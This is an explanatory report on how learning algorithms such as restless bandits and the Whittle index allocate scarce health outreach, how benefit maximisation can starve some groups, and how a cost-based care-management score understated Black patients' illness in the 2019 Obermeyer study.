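# How learning algorithms that allocate health support can treat people unfairly, and how to correct them

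## How a learning algorithm decides who gets scarce health support

Many health programmes have far more participants than their staff can reach personally. Automated messages can go to everyone at almost no cost, but a phone call from a health worker, a home monitor or a visit from a care team uses scarce time or equipment. In this report, *health support* means scarce help of this kind that is added to a health programme. Some programmes now let a learning algorithm choose who receives it, and the algorithm chooses again every week or month for as long as the programme runs.

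*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one group had 3,000 participants and health workers could make 300 calls to them in a week. In a phone programme of that size, staff could call people in order of enrolment, or start with those most likely to drop out, or with those for whom a call would make the most difference. The last two are often different people, because someone about to leave may be past persuading. The next week, staff have to choose again from a changed population, because some people will have stopped taking part and others will have come back, mostly without any call.

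### States, actions and rewards

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest model of this decision, which comes from an Indian maternal health programme that sends recorded advice by phone. Each week, a participant's *state* is engaged if they listened to at least one recorded message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged otherwise. The two possible *actions* are to call the participant or not. The *reward* is 1 for an engaged participant and 0 for anyone else, so the weekly total is the number of engaged participants. The *budget*, K, is the number of calls that staff can make in a week. A *policy* is the rule, learned from data, that uses everyone's current state to choose at most K people to call.

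Each participant has four *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of being engaged next week from either state, with or without a call. For the two invented participants below, a call makes no difference while they are engaged, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Chance of being engaged next week | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Not engaged now, no call | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Not engaged now, call | 0.4 | 0.9 |
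| Engaged now, call or no call | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Participant A rarely starts listening again without help but tends to continue once back, while participant B often stops and starts again. In the model, a participant's prospects depend only on their current state and the action taken, so someone who lapsed yesterday after a year of listening has the same prospects as if they had not listened for a year.

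The same terms refer to different things in other programmes. Oralytics is a study of an app that encourages tooth-brushing. Its algorithm can send a message an hour before each of the user's two usual daily brushing times, and the reward is how long the user then brushes (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*). In some programmes the state is hidden most of the time. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) models patients whose pill-taking the staff can see only when they make contact. Between contacts, the algorithm uses the probability that a patient is off treatment. If a patient has a 0.1 chance of lapsing in each period and a 0.2 chance of recovering alone, that probability is 0.1 in the period after a contact, then 0.17, then 0.22, and it levels off at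 one third.

Their model also assumes that outreach always improves a patient's chances compared with no contact. That is reasonable enough for calls about medication, but it rules out the possibility that some patients would do worse after a call.

### Counting later effects

A call matters mainly for what happens after next week. The usual way to count this is to add up rewards over time with a *discount factor*, β, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward. The *value* of a state s under a policy is

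V(s) = expected total of R(now) + β R(next week) + β² R(the week after) + …

With β = 0.9, an engaged week five weeks from now counts for 0.59 of an engaged week today. The Bellman equation puts the endless sum in a short form, in which the value of a state equals this week's reward plus β times the expected value of next week's state. For two states, that gives two equations with two unknowns. If nobody ever calls them, A's value is 6.8 when engaged and 3.2 when not, and B's is 6.7 and 5.5. Being engaged today is worth 3.6 discounted weeks to A but only 1.2 to B, because B would probably return soon after disengaging, even without a call.

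*Reinforcement learning* means learning from data which actions lead to the most reward over time. If the transition probabilities are known, or the data are good enough to estimate them, a computer can solve the Bellman equations directly. Q-learning doesn't need these probabilities. It keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each pair of state and action. After each observed step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A contextual bandit is simpler because it learns only which action brings the most immediate reward in each state.

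Methods also differ in when they learn. An *online* algorithm keeps learning while people use it; the one in Oralytics updates once a week. An *offline* algorithm learns from records collected under an earlier policy. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that most healthcare work is offline because trying unsafe actions on patients is unacceptable.

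A greedy rule looks only at next week. Suppose that A and B are both not engaged and there is time for one call. The greedy rule would call B, because a call raises B's chance of engagement by 0.4 and A's by only 0.3. Mate and colleagues found that such a rule did worse than choosing people at random in simulations that mixed people who recover by themselves with people who leave for good once they lapse, a mix they designed to be hard for the greedy rule. The simulations of Niño-Mora and Pellitero García were less unfavorable to the greedy rule, but it could still do much worse than rules that look further ahead when capacity was tight.

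### Many people and one budget

This calculation would be enough if there were only one participant. The real problem is harder because participants share a budget, so calling one person means someone else does not get a call.

The standard model is the *restless bandit*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the classic multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several machines to play, and a machine that nobody plays stays as it was. Gittins and Jones showed in the 1970s that the gambler does best by giving each machine a score that depends on that machine alone and playing the one with the highest score. In the late 1980s the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that unplayed machines stay the same. People in a health programme are restless in this sense, since they change state whether or not anyone helps them. Formally, there are N people, each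 with their own transition probabilities. The policy may help at most K of them per round, and the aim is to maximise the total discounted reward across everybody.

An exact solution would have to specify what to do in every combination of people's states. For 3,000 people with two states each, the number of combinations has more than 900 digits. Better mathematics does not make the general problem easy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time (reviewed in Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). Their proof holds even when the states change without any randomness.

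### The Whittle index

Whittle got around this by loosening the budget so that the policy makes K calls per week on average, instead of at most K every week. A standard technique, Lagrangian relaxation, then turns the limit into a price, which can be thought of as a subsidy, λ, that the planner collects for each person left alone in a given week. Nobody pays this subsidy; it represents the value that a call could have had elsewhere. With the subsidy in place, participants no longer compete with one another, and the one enormous problem splits into N small ones. For each person, the planner only has to decide whether a call, given that person's current state, is worth giving up λ.

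Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the long-term worth Q of the two options as Bellman equations:

Q(no call) = R(s) + λ + β × expected value of next week's state without a call

Q(call) = R(s) + β × expected value of next week's state with a call

The *Whittle index* of a person in state s is the subsidy at which the two are equal. With two states, the index is what remains after setting one line equal to the other and cancelling R(s):

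index = β × (rise in the chance of being engaged next week) × (value of being engaged − value of not being engaged)

So the score multiplies how much a call changes next week by how much next week matters for the weeks after it. The two values on the right also depend on the subsidy, so in general a computer finds the index by binary search. It tries a subsidy, solves the person's small problem, and raises the subsidy if calling is still better or lowers it if not. A and B don't need this search. At the break-even subsidy, never calling is as good as any other plan. Under that plan the subsidy comes in every week whatever the state, so it cancels out of the difference between the values, and the earlier differences of 3.6 and 1.2 still hold. When not engaged, A has an index of 0.9 × 0.3 × 3.57 = 0.96, and B has an index of 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.22 = 0.44.

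The single call therefore goes to A, whereas the greedy rule would have sent it to B. These figures mean that one call adds about 0.96 of a discounted engaged week to A's future and 0.44 to B's. If A were already engaged this week, A's index would be 0 and B would get the call. Each week, the programme looks up each participant's index for their current state, sorts everyone from highest to lowest and calls the top K.

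The ranking only makes sense if each person's problem is *indexable*, meaning that as the subsidy rises from very low to very high, the set of states in which it is best to leave the person alone only grows. If a small subsidy were enough to justify leaving someone alone and a larger one were not, no single number could sum up their priority. A and B meet this condition because, when not engaged, each is worth calling for any subsidy up to their index and for none above it. More detailed models can be difficult to work with, and *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) says that a formula for the index is generally hard to obtain even where the index exists. Practitioners do not worry much about this, and *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls the index a useful heuristic in many settings where nobody has proved indexability.

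Ranking by the index is a heuristic and is not optimal in general, because the loosened problem allows a busy week to borrow calls from a quiet one, which the real programme cannot do. Whittle conjectured that the loss per person would vanish as N and K grow together in a fixed ratio. Weber and Weiss later showed that this is true only under an extra stability condition, which Niño-Mora describes as typically hard to check. In a simulation with 1,000 calls a week, *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) found that a different approximation, which treats the population as a continuous mass, earned about 20% more reward per call than the index.

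### From past records to this week's list

All of this assumes known transition probabilities, which no programme has. Programmes do have weekly records of each past participant's state, whether there was a call, and the state that followed, along with what the participant reported at enrolment (age, education, income bracket, language and so on).

One person's records are too short to yield four probabilities, particularly the two that involve a call, because most people have received one call or none. The usual solution is to pool data from people who seem alike. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters by how they behaved in weeks without a call. They then trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to predict a new participant's cluster from the enrolment data. Clusters built on behaviour matched participants' actual probabilities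 with an average error of 0.027, against 0.228 for clusters built on enrolment data alone. This is a good reason to cluster by behaviour, but it also suggests that enrolment data predict behaviour rather poorly, and the programme has no other data on a newcomer.

Some clusters contained no calls, so the team had to fill in the effect of a call there using a rule of thumb. The index depends on this effect, which is the quantity the records contain the least evidence about.

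Forty clusters and two states give only 80 possible index values, so a computer can calculate them once and store them. Each week the software reads everyone's state from the message logs, looks up the index and sorts the list. It also applies extra rules, such as no second call within a set number of weeks. It then sends the top of the list to the health workers' phones.

Researchers call this two-step design *predict-then-optimise* because it first fits the probabilities as accurately as possible, then computes the best policy as if they were true. Its weakness is that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better decisions, since an error matters only if it changes who gets a call, as even a small one can near the cut-off. Decision-focused learning instead trains the prediction model to make the resulting list as good as possible. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on seven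 weeks of programme records, with 18 calls a week for groups of about 640 people. The two-step method made more accurate predictions, but they estimated that its calls led to only about 15 more messages heard than no calls at all, which was no better than choosing people at random. They estimated about 50 more for the decision-focused method.

Those are estimates because nobody placed the calls. They come from *off-policy evaluation*, which judges a new policy on data gathered under an older one. Importance sampling, a common form, gives more weight to stretches of the record where the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done, and less to the rest. If the old policy rarely called a certain kind of person, the estimate for them depends on a few cases and can vary widely, and if it never called them, there are no cases to reweight.

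### Equal access or equal outcomes

The reward adds up engaged weeks regardless of whose they are, so it does not account for fairness. To judge whether the resulting list is fair, we first have to say what should be equal.

*Equality of access* means that people have similar chances of receiving support. *Equity of outcomes* means that groups end up with similar results, even if this takes unequal amounts of support. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) formally defines a related distinction. In its example, the Australian child care subsidy, equality would give every family the same amount, and strict equity would give each family exactly what it needs to pay for care. In epidemiology, *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025) distinguishes between distributing vaccine evenly and evening out the burden of illness per person, and uses the second to measure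 how equitable a strategy is.

The case for looking at outcomes is that patients differ in their chances of recovery before any programme reaches them, as *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) points out, so equal treatment can leave the original gap in place. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, that equal access may send equipment to people who would improve without it, at the expense of people who need it. However, access is easy to promise and easy to verify from a log of calls. Outcomes are harder to promise because they depend on what people do afterwards, and predicting them for a whole population is as hard as the restless bandit problem itself. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) takes a third position, defining health equity as a fair and just opportunity for everyone to attain their highest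 level of health, which does not require that everyone end up at the same level.

Giving A and B equal access does not give them equal benefits or outcomes. Suppose neither is engaged and each gets one call. The benefit is 0.96 for A and 0.44 for B, and A can then expect 4.2 discounted engaged weeks while B can expect 5.9. Giving A more calls than B would bring their outcomes closer. Here that also helps maximise the total, because A is both worse off and easier to help. The two aims conflict when a call does least for the person who is worst off. Zhao concludes that no single fairness measure can settle a dispute over allocation, and asks researchers to report several and say which one they chose to pursue.

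### Measuring the result

Five measures cover most of what researchers report. Suppose the 3,000 participants live in four districts and the outcome is the share of weeks a person is engaged.

| District | Participants | Calls this week | Share of calls | Chance of a call | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,200 | 180 | 60% | 15% | 0.8 |
| South | 900 | 75 | 25% | 8.3% | 0.6 |
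| East | 600 | 30 | 10% | 5% | 0.4 |
| West | 300 | 15 | 5% | 5% | 0.6 |

The *share of support per group* measures access, but it means little unless compared with the group's size. For example, North has 40% of the participants and gets 60% of the calls. The *average outcome per group* is the group's total reward divided by its number of members and, here, by the number of weeks. West and East have the same access but different outcomes, so the table needs both columns.

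The other three measures condense the outcomes into one number. The *gap between groups* is the highest average minus the lowest, here 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The *outcome of the worst-off group* is East's 0.4. The *Gini index*, which economists use for incomes, takes every pair of groups into account:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of groups) ÷ (2 × n² × mean)

where xᵢ is the average outcome of group i, n is the number of groups and the mean is the plain mean of the group averages. The six pairs of districts differ by 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which makes 1.2, or 2.4 with each pair counted in both directions. The mean is 0.6. The Gini index is therefore 2.4 ÷ (2 × 16 × 0.6) = 0.125. It is 0 when all groups have the same outcome. People often describe 1 as the other extreme, but with n groups the highest possible value is (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for four districts, so Gini figures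 from studies with different numbers of groups do not compare directly.

Killian and colleagues apply the index to group averages because a large group would otherwise look well off merely for being large. The drawback is that West's 300 people together count as much as North's 1,200.

A well-known flaw of both the gap and the Gini index is that they can improve without anyone benefiting. If engagement in every district fell to East's level of 0.4, both would drop to zero, although 2,400 people would be worse off and nobody better off. The outcome of the worst-off group would stay at 0.4, which correctly indicates that East had gained nothing. But it wouldn't reflect the losses elsewhere, so the overall average has to be reported with it.

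West gets 15 calls a week, and an average over so few calls is weak evidence of whether calls work as well there as in North. In a group this small, noise may obscure a real difference, and Zhao warns against treating an estimated difference near zero as proof that calls work equally well.

Group averages also don't show how support is distributed within a group. South's share of support would be the same whether its 75 weekly calls reached 75 new people each week or the same 75 all year. Trella and colleagues suggest a measure that doesn't use groups, found by calculating each person's average reward over time, ranking these averages from lowest to highest, and taking the value a quarter of the way up.

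## Why maximising total benefit can leave the same people out

A *benefit-maximising policy* gives support wherever it adds most to the total reward, whoever receives it. Take a phone programme with 30 patients in three groups of ten, and staff time for ten calls a week, at most one per patient. To keep the arithmetic short, a patient's chance of being engaged in a given week depends only on their group and on whether they get a call that week. (Groups A and B have no connection with the earlier participants A and B.)

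| Group | Chance of being engaged, no call | Chance of being engaged, call | Gain from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With no calls, 5 + 2 + 8 = 15 patients engage on average. Each call to A raises the expected number engaged by 0.4, and each call to B raises it by 0.2. Calls to C add nothing because its patients listen well anyway. The benefit-maximising policy therefore gives A all ten calls, which raises the expected number engaged to 9 + 2 + 8 = 19. Moving one call from A to B would lower that total by 0.2.

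The calls widen the gap between A and B from 0.3 to 0.7, yet the Gini index improves slightly. Without calls, the three pairs of groups differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 and the mean is 0.5, so the index is 2.4 ÷ 9 = 0.267. With calls, the pairs differ by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 and the mean is 0.633, so the index is 2.8 ÷ 11.4 = 0.246. The index falls because it divides the total difference by the mean, and the mean grows faster. The worst-off group's outcome stays at 0.2, which correctly shows that the calls did nothing for B.

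The ranking also depends on how one measures a gain. A call doubles a B patient's chance of being engaged but multiplies an A patient's by only 1.8, so B benefits more in relative terms. This doesn't affect the policy, because the reward is the number of engaged patients, and ten calls produce four more of them in A and two more in B.

Killian and colleagues describe a similar case, a diabetes programme that can send out only a few blood-sugar monitors each month. Patients who are comfortable with technology improve quickly with a monitor. A second group responds less, and a third dislikes the technology but improves without it. If the programme maximises total improvement, it sends the monitors to the first group. The second group could also reach a healthy level, but they would need a monitor for roughly twice as long.

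### How a small difference becomes total exclusion

A's gain in the example is twice B's, but A would still get every call if the gap were much smaller. Suppose a call raised B's chance from 0.2 to 0.59, a gain of 0.39 against A's 0.4. Giving all ten calls to B instead would mean 0.1 fewer engaged patients per week on average, or one fewer every ten weeks. To avoid that loss, the policy leaves ten people without any calls, because it ranks the gains and ignores how far apart they are.

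If the gains stay the same, the ranking stays the same each week. After a year, each patient in A has had 52 calls and each patient in B has had none. This is *starvation*, in which a person or group never or almost never receives support over many rounds. It can happen without anyone intending it, because each week's list is defensible on its own, with calls going where they do the most good that week.

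Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, give the general rule for a strict ranking of groups. A person's chance of support is:

- 1, if the budget covers their group and every group ranked above it
- (budget − number of people in higher groups) ÷ (number of people in their own group), if the budget runs out partway through their group
- 0, if the budget runs out before reaching their group

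With 15 calls a week, a patient's chance of a call would be 1 in A, 0.5 in B and 0 in C. If five more patients like those in A joined the programme, the chance in B would fall to 0, even though B's patients had not changed.

Moon and Guha also show that disparities under scarcity can look small or large depending on the measure. Using shelter data from a large North American city, they considered a policy that gives families priority over single adults for permanent housing, with enough places for 5% of the shelter population. Refugees would then have a 5.5% chance of a place and everyone else 4.4%. An administrator might consider this difference of about one percentage point acceptable, but to a person waiting for housing, it means that refugees have a 26% better chance. Giving 70% of the places to families and 30% to single adults would reduce the refugees' relative advantage to 13%.

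Real policies are less rigid than the three-group example because priorities change with people's states. Someone who starts listening again can drop down the list, which frees a call for someone else. But some people may still never get a call. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 people over 100 rounds, with ten receiving help in each round. An equal split would have given everyone ten turns, but under the Whittle index almost half never had one. According to Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, the people left out under the index would also benefit from help, though less than those chosen.

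Li and Varakantham suggest that neglect can reinforce itself. A person who never gets help may stop taking part and reach a state where a call achieves little, which makes a call even less likely. This is plausible, but their simulation counts how often each person was chosen, so we can't use it to work out how much of the neglect arises this way. A two-state model would also leave out slow damage, because it doesn't track how long someone has gone without help. A programme that never calls B's patients also gathers no new evidence about what a call does for them, so if the estimate of 0.2 is too low, it won't be corrected.

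### When the neediest gain most

Maximising benefit does not always work against people who are badly off. It depends on how benefit relates to need, and Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the two quantities side by side. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with support, Y(0) their outcome without it, and X what the programme knows about them. Then:

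baseline = E[Y(0) | X]

benefit = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Here E[… | X] means the average among people with the same X. Targeting by need, which researchers often call *risk-based targeting*, starts with the people who have the worst baseline, while targeting by benefit starts with those who have the largest difference. In the three-group example, B comes first under targeting by need and A comes first under targeting by benefit. If B gets all ten calls, 5 + 4 + 8 = 17 patients engage, two fewer than when A gets them.

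If a call instead brings any patient up to 0.9, the gains become 0.4 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C, so B comes first on both criteria. The benefit-maximising policy gives B all ten calls, and 5 + 9 + 8 = 22 patients engage. The Gini index falls from 0.267 to 0.121, and the lowest group outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But A now has the lowest outcome, and its patients no longer get any calls, even though they would gain as much from one as before. The policy serves the neediest group first here because that group gains most, and it can still leave another group without calls.

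The variant describes help that works in almost any circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of a large cash subsidy to prevent homelessness. If the subsidy nearly always works, predicting who would otherwise become homeless is enough to target it well.

Other kinds of help depend on things that the worst-off tend to lack. *Systematic review and critical methodological appraisal of community-based falls prevention economic models* uses the term "double jeopardy" for cases where vulnerable people get less out of the same programme, or get a worse version of it. It also notes that people with a shorter life expectancy have fewer years to benefit from an improvement. A policy that maximises healthy years would rank them lower even if the programme worked equally well for them. Only seven of the reviewed models, about 15%, distinguished vulnerable subgroups.

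Sometimes the people in the middle gain most, as group A does. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses an experiment in which over 53,000 college students could receive reminders to renew their financial aid. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those with an intermediate chance of renewing worked best. In one year, reminding everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37%. By the paper's estimate, reminding a well-chosen half would have achieved about three quarters of that gain.

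Ranking people by expected benefit from a health programme can favour those already doing well or those doing less well. In a smoking-cessation study, a standard model favoured smokers who were already doing well, while in an Indian phone programme the least engaged mothers gained most. The people who benefit most can even differ between two outcomes of the same programme. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) summarises two analyses of an experiment in Oregon that extended Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The people whose blood pressure improved had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare, so ranking by this benefit would favour people whom the health system had underserved. For depression, older people who already had extensive health problems benefited most.

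### The case for maximising benefit, and the objections

The simplest argument for the benefit-maximising policy is that staff time is scarce and this policy gets the most health out of each hour. Calling B first means two fewer patients engage each week, and those two are worse off too. Ignoring benefit altogether can reduce total benefit much more. Herlihy and colleagues simulated 100 people, with 20 receiving help per round, and found that taking turns achieved only 57% of the improvement that the Whittle index did.

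The policy is also impartial in one sense, since it counts each extra engaged patient equally, whichever group they belong to. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximising the average by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anybody. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 30 patients would have a 63% chance of being engaged if the calls went to A and 57% if they went to B. But the actual patients never face this gamble. B's patients are in B every week, and they do not share in the gains that justify the policy.

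Extreme scarcity seems to strengthen the case for efficiency. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models the allocation of ventilators between worse-off patients and patients who would gain more from treatment. The planner in the model is willing to treat the worst-off first when supply is good, but favours efficiency more as ventilators become scarcer. Moon and Guha find that relative disparities are largest under extreme scarcity, so the argument for a strict ranking is strongest when the ranking excludes the most people.

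One objection is that need should count in its own right. *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* uses the term "vertical equity" for giving more resources to people with greater needs. On this view, B's patients should get calls because eight in ten of them are disengaged in a typical week, and the smaller effect of each call may be a reason to call them more often. But need can't be the only consideration. If another group had only a 0.1 chance of being engaged and calls could not improve it, that group would be needier than B, yet calling it would help nobody. B has a stronger claim because calls do help its patients.

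A second objection is that B's patients may gain less because of the same circumstances that put them behind. If calls work poorly because these patients share a phone or are at work when staff ring, ranking by gain penalises them again for those circumstances. For *Impactibility Models*, Lewis interviewed people at thirty American organisations that build, use or appraise predictive models in health care. Some of these models leave out the patients least likely to respond to preventive care, and Lewis warned of "important implications for equity and access". Inoue is more optimistic, because a programme that knows who does not respond can offer them something else, but the programme in the example has only calls to offer.

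Patients in B also have a claim to a fair chance, since all of them would benefit from a call but none can get one. Herlihy and colleagues argue that patients have little reason to join a programme on these terms. Many clinicians report anguish when scarcity forces them to refuse a patient a treatment that would help, and they may resort to improvised or worse care instead. A weekly lottery among all 30 patients would give everyone a chance, but on average a third of the calls would go to C, where they have no effect, and 17 patients would engage, no more than if B got every call. Moon and Guha accept that lotteries have a stronger claim to procedural fairness, but note that lotteries may be unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

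Part of this disagreement is about how much weight to give an engaged patient in B relative to one in A. A planner who counts one engaged patient in B as worth more than two in A should give every call to B, and a planner who uses a weight below two should give every call to A. The weight determines which group gets the calls, but it doesn't address the claim to a fair chance, because at almost any weight the other group gets nothing.

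### Evidence on targeting by risk and by benefit

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested both approaches on data from five randomised trials. The trials covered capital grants for very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but in the job-training trial the average benefit was about the same at every level of risk. In all five, the estimates were too uncertain to support firm conclusions, and people with the same risk differed greatly in how much they appeared to benefit.

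When the ranking used only information that a programme would have, targeting by benefit was clearly better than targeting by risk in just one trial, which studied class sizes. Targeting by risk did at least as well in the trials of capital grants and licorice. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better prediction of benefit by letting the ranking use people's actual outcomes, which no programme could know in advance. With this information, targeting by benefit produced a significantly larger total benefit in every trial. This result is best read as an upper limit on what better prediction could achieve.

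Sharma and Wilder also calculated how strongly a planner would have to favour high-risk people for targeting by risk to be the better choice. Where targeting by benefit worked at all, the planner would typically have to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th. That is more than double the weight that reverses the ranking in the three-group example. They conclude that poor data is the main obstacle to targeting by benefit, and that a preference for helping worse-off people matters less. They add that this conclusion assumes a planner who judges policies by their outcomes, so it does not settle whether vulnerable people have a claim to help regardless of results.

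Targeting by risk is practical because risk is easier to estimate than benefit. A programme can estimate baseline risk from ordinary records, but benefit is the difference between a person's outcomes with and without support, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that targeting by risk can be competitive with targeting by benefit when the two are strongly correlated, or when samples are too small to estimate benefit reliably.

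Where benefit is easier to estimate, ranking by need alone tends to look worse. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues studied whether the poorest households in Kenya gained most from a charity's cash transfers or sometimes lacked the means to make full use of the money. They found that targeting only the most deprived was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". Liu and colleagues describe a US scheme that required unemployed people to attend employment services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits. Better predictions did not help identify who would gain from the services, because the predicted length of a spell was generally unrelated to the gain.

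In some programmes, giving priority to the worst-off people hardly changes which policy is best. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) analyses US job-training data in which most people did not benefit and the gains were small compared with existing differences in earnings. No way of assigning the training could help the lowest earners much, so a planner who gave them priority would choose practically the same policy as one who didn't.

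The medical results look more dramatic but need careful interpretation. Inoue reports that, in a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment, treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while treating those with a positive estimated benefit reduced it by 9.36 points. Some of this difference is due to how the groups were defined, since the second excludes everyone with no estimated benefit.

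Community Care of North Carolina, a care programme that served more than 1.6 million Medicaid members, has put targeting by benefit into practice. It could give intensive support to fewer than 1% of its members at a time. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, explain how the programme moved from ranking patients by risk to ranking them by an "impactability score", an estimate of how much money support would save. They estimated savings of $5,922 per patient over six months among the 5,000 highest scorers, compared with $2,748 for the most frequent users of emergency departments and $1,650 for patients with the highest scores on a standard measure of medical risk. These figures probably overstate the new score's advantage, because DuBard and Jackson developed it on the same patients and the comparison was not randomised.

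About 72% of the highest scorers had three or more chronic conditions, compared with 6% of low scorers, so need and expected savings overlapped considerably. But the score still ranked most of the sickest patients too low for priority. In one group of 337 members who had diabetes and were on dialysis, 299 fell below the threshold the programme used to decide whom to contact first.

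## When the reward or the data misrepresent people's needs

Targeting support by need or by benefit requires measuring them, but programmes usually have only a *proxy*, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the one that matters. The North Carolina score, for example, estimated financial savings, but support can help a dialysis patient a lot without saving money. In another American care programme, a score that predicted spending instead of illness put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

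### The 2019 study of a care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software scores patients to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. According to KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), the score came from the company Optum, and health systems used it for 100 million people.

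The score uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The system prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and records of the patients' later health. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and asked whether people with the same score were equally healthy in the year that the score was about. An unbiased score would satisfy

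E[H | score, Black] = E[H | score, White]

where H is a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

The score failed this test, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated a corrected list by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among the automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real correction would probably achieve less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which could not be known in advance.

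The score nevertheless accurately predicted patients' medical costs in the coming year. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 lower per year than White patients'. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust in the health system and discrimination within it. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate Black patients' illness.

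The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
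| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample. Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled their share of the highest-ranked group. The illness model was worse at identifying expensive patients, but that is a serious drawback only if the programme is meant to find them.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, and they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

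When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures cover only who gets selected, and the study did not test whether the new selection would make anyone healthier. The programme still relied on the assumption that the neediest patients gain most.

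### What has happened since

The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, lists a 2019 report that New York's financial and health regulators had written to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. A federal regulation came later, in 2024. It forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" at organisations that receive federal health funding. The compliance date was May 1, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). As that date approached, the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that new policy priorities and a reorganisation of the health department had made enforcement less certain. In January 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, called for equity audits of healthcare AI and a community veto over it. Digital Health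 Insights' report on the proposal, *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026), opens with the 2019 study.

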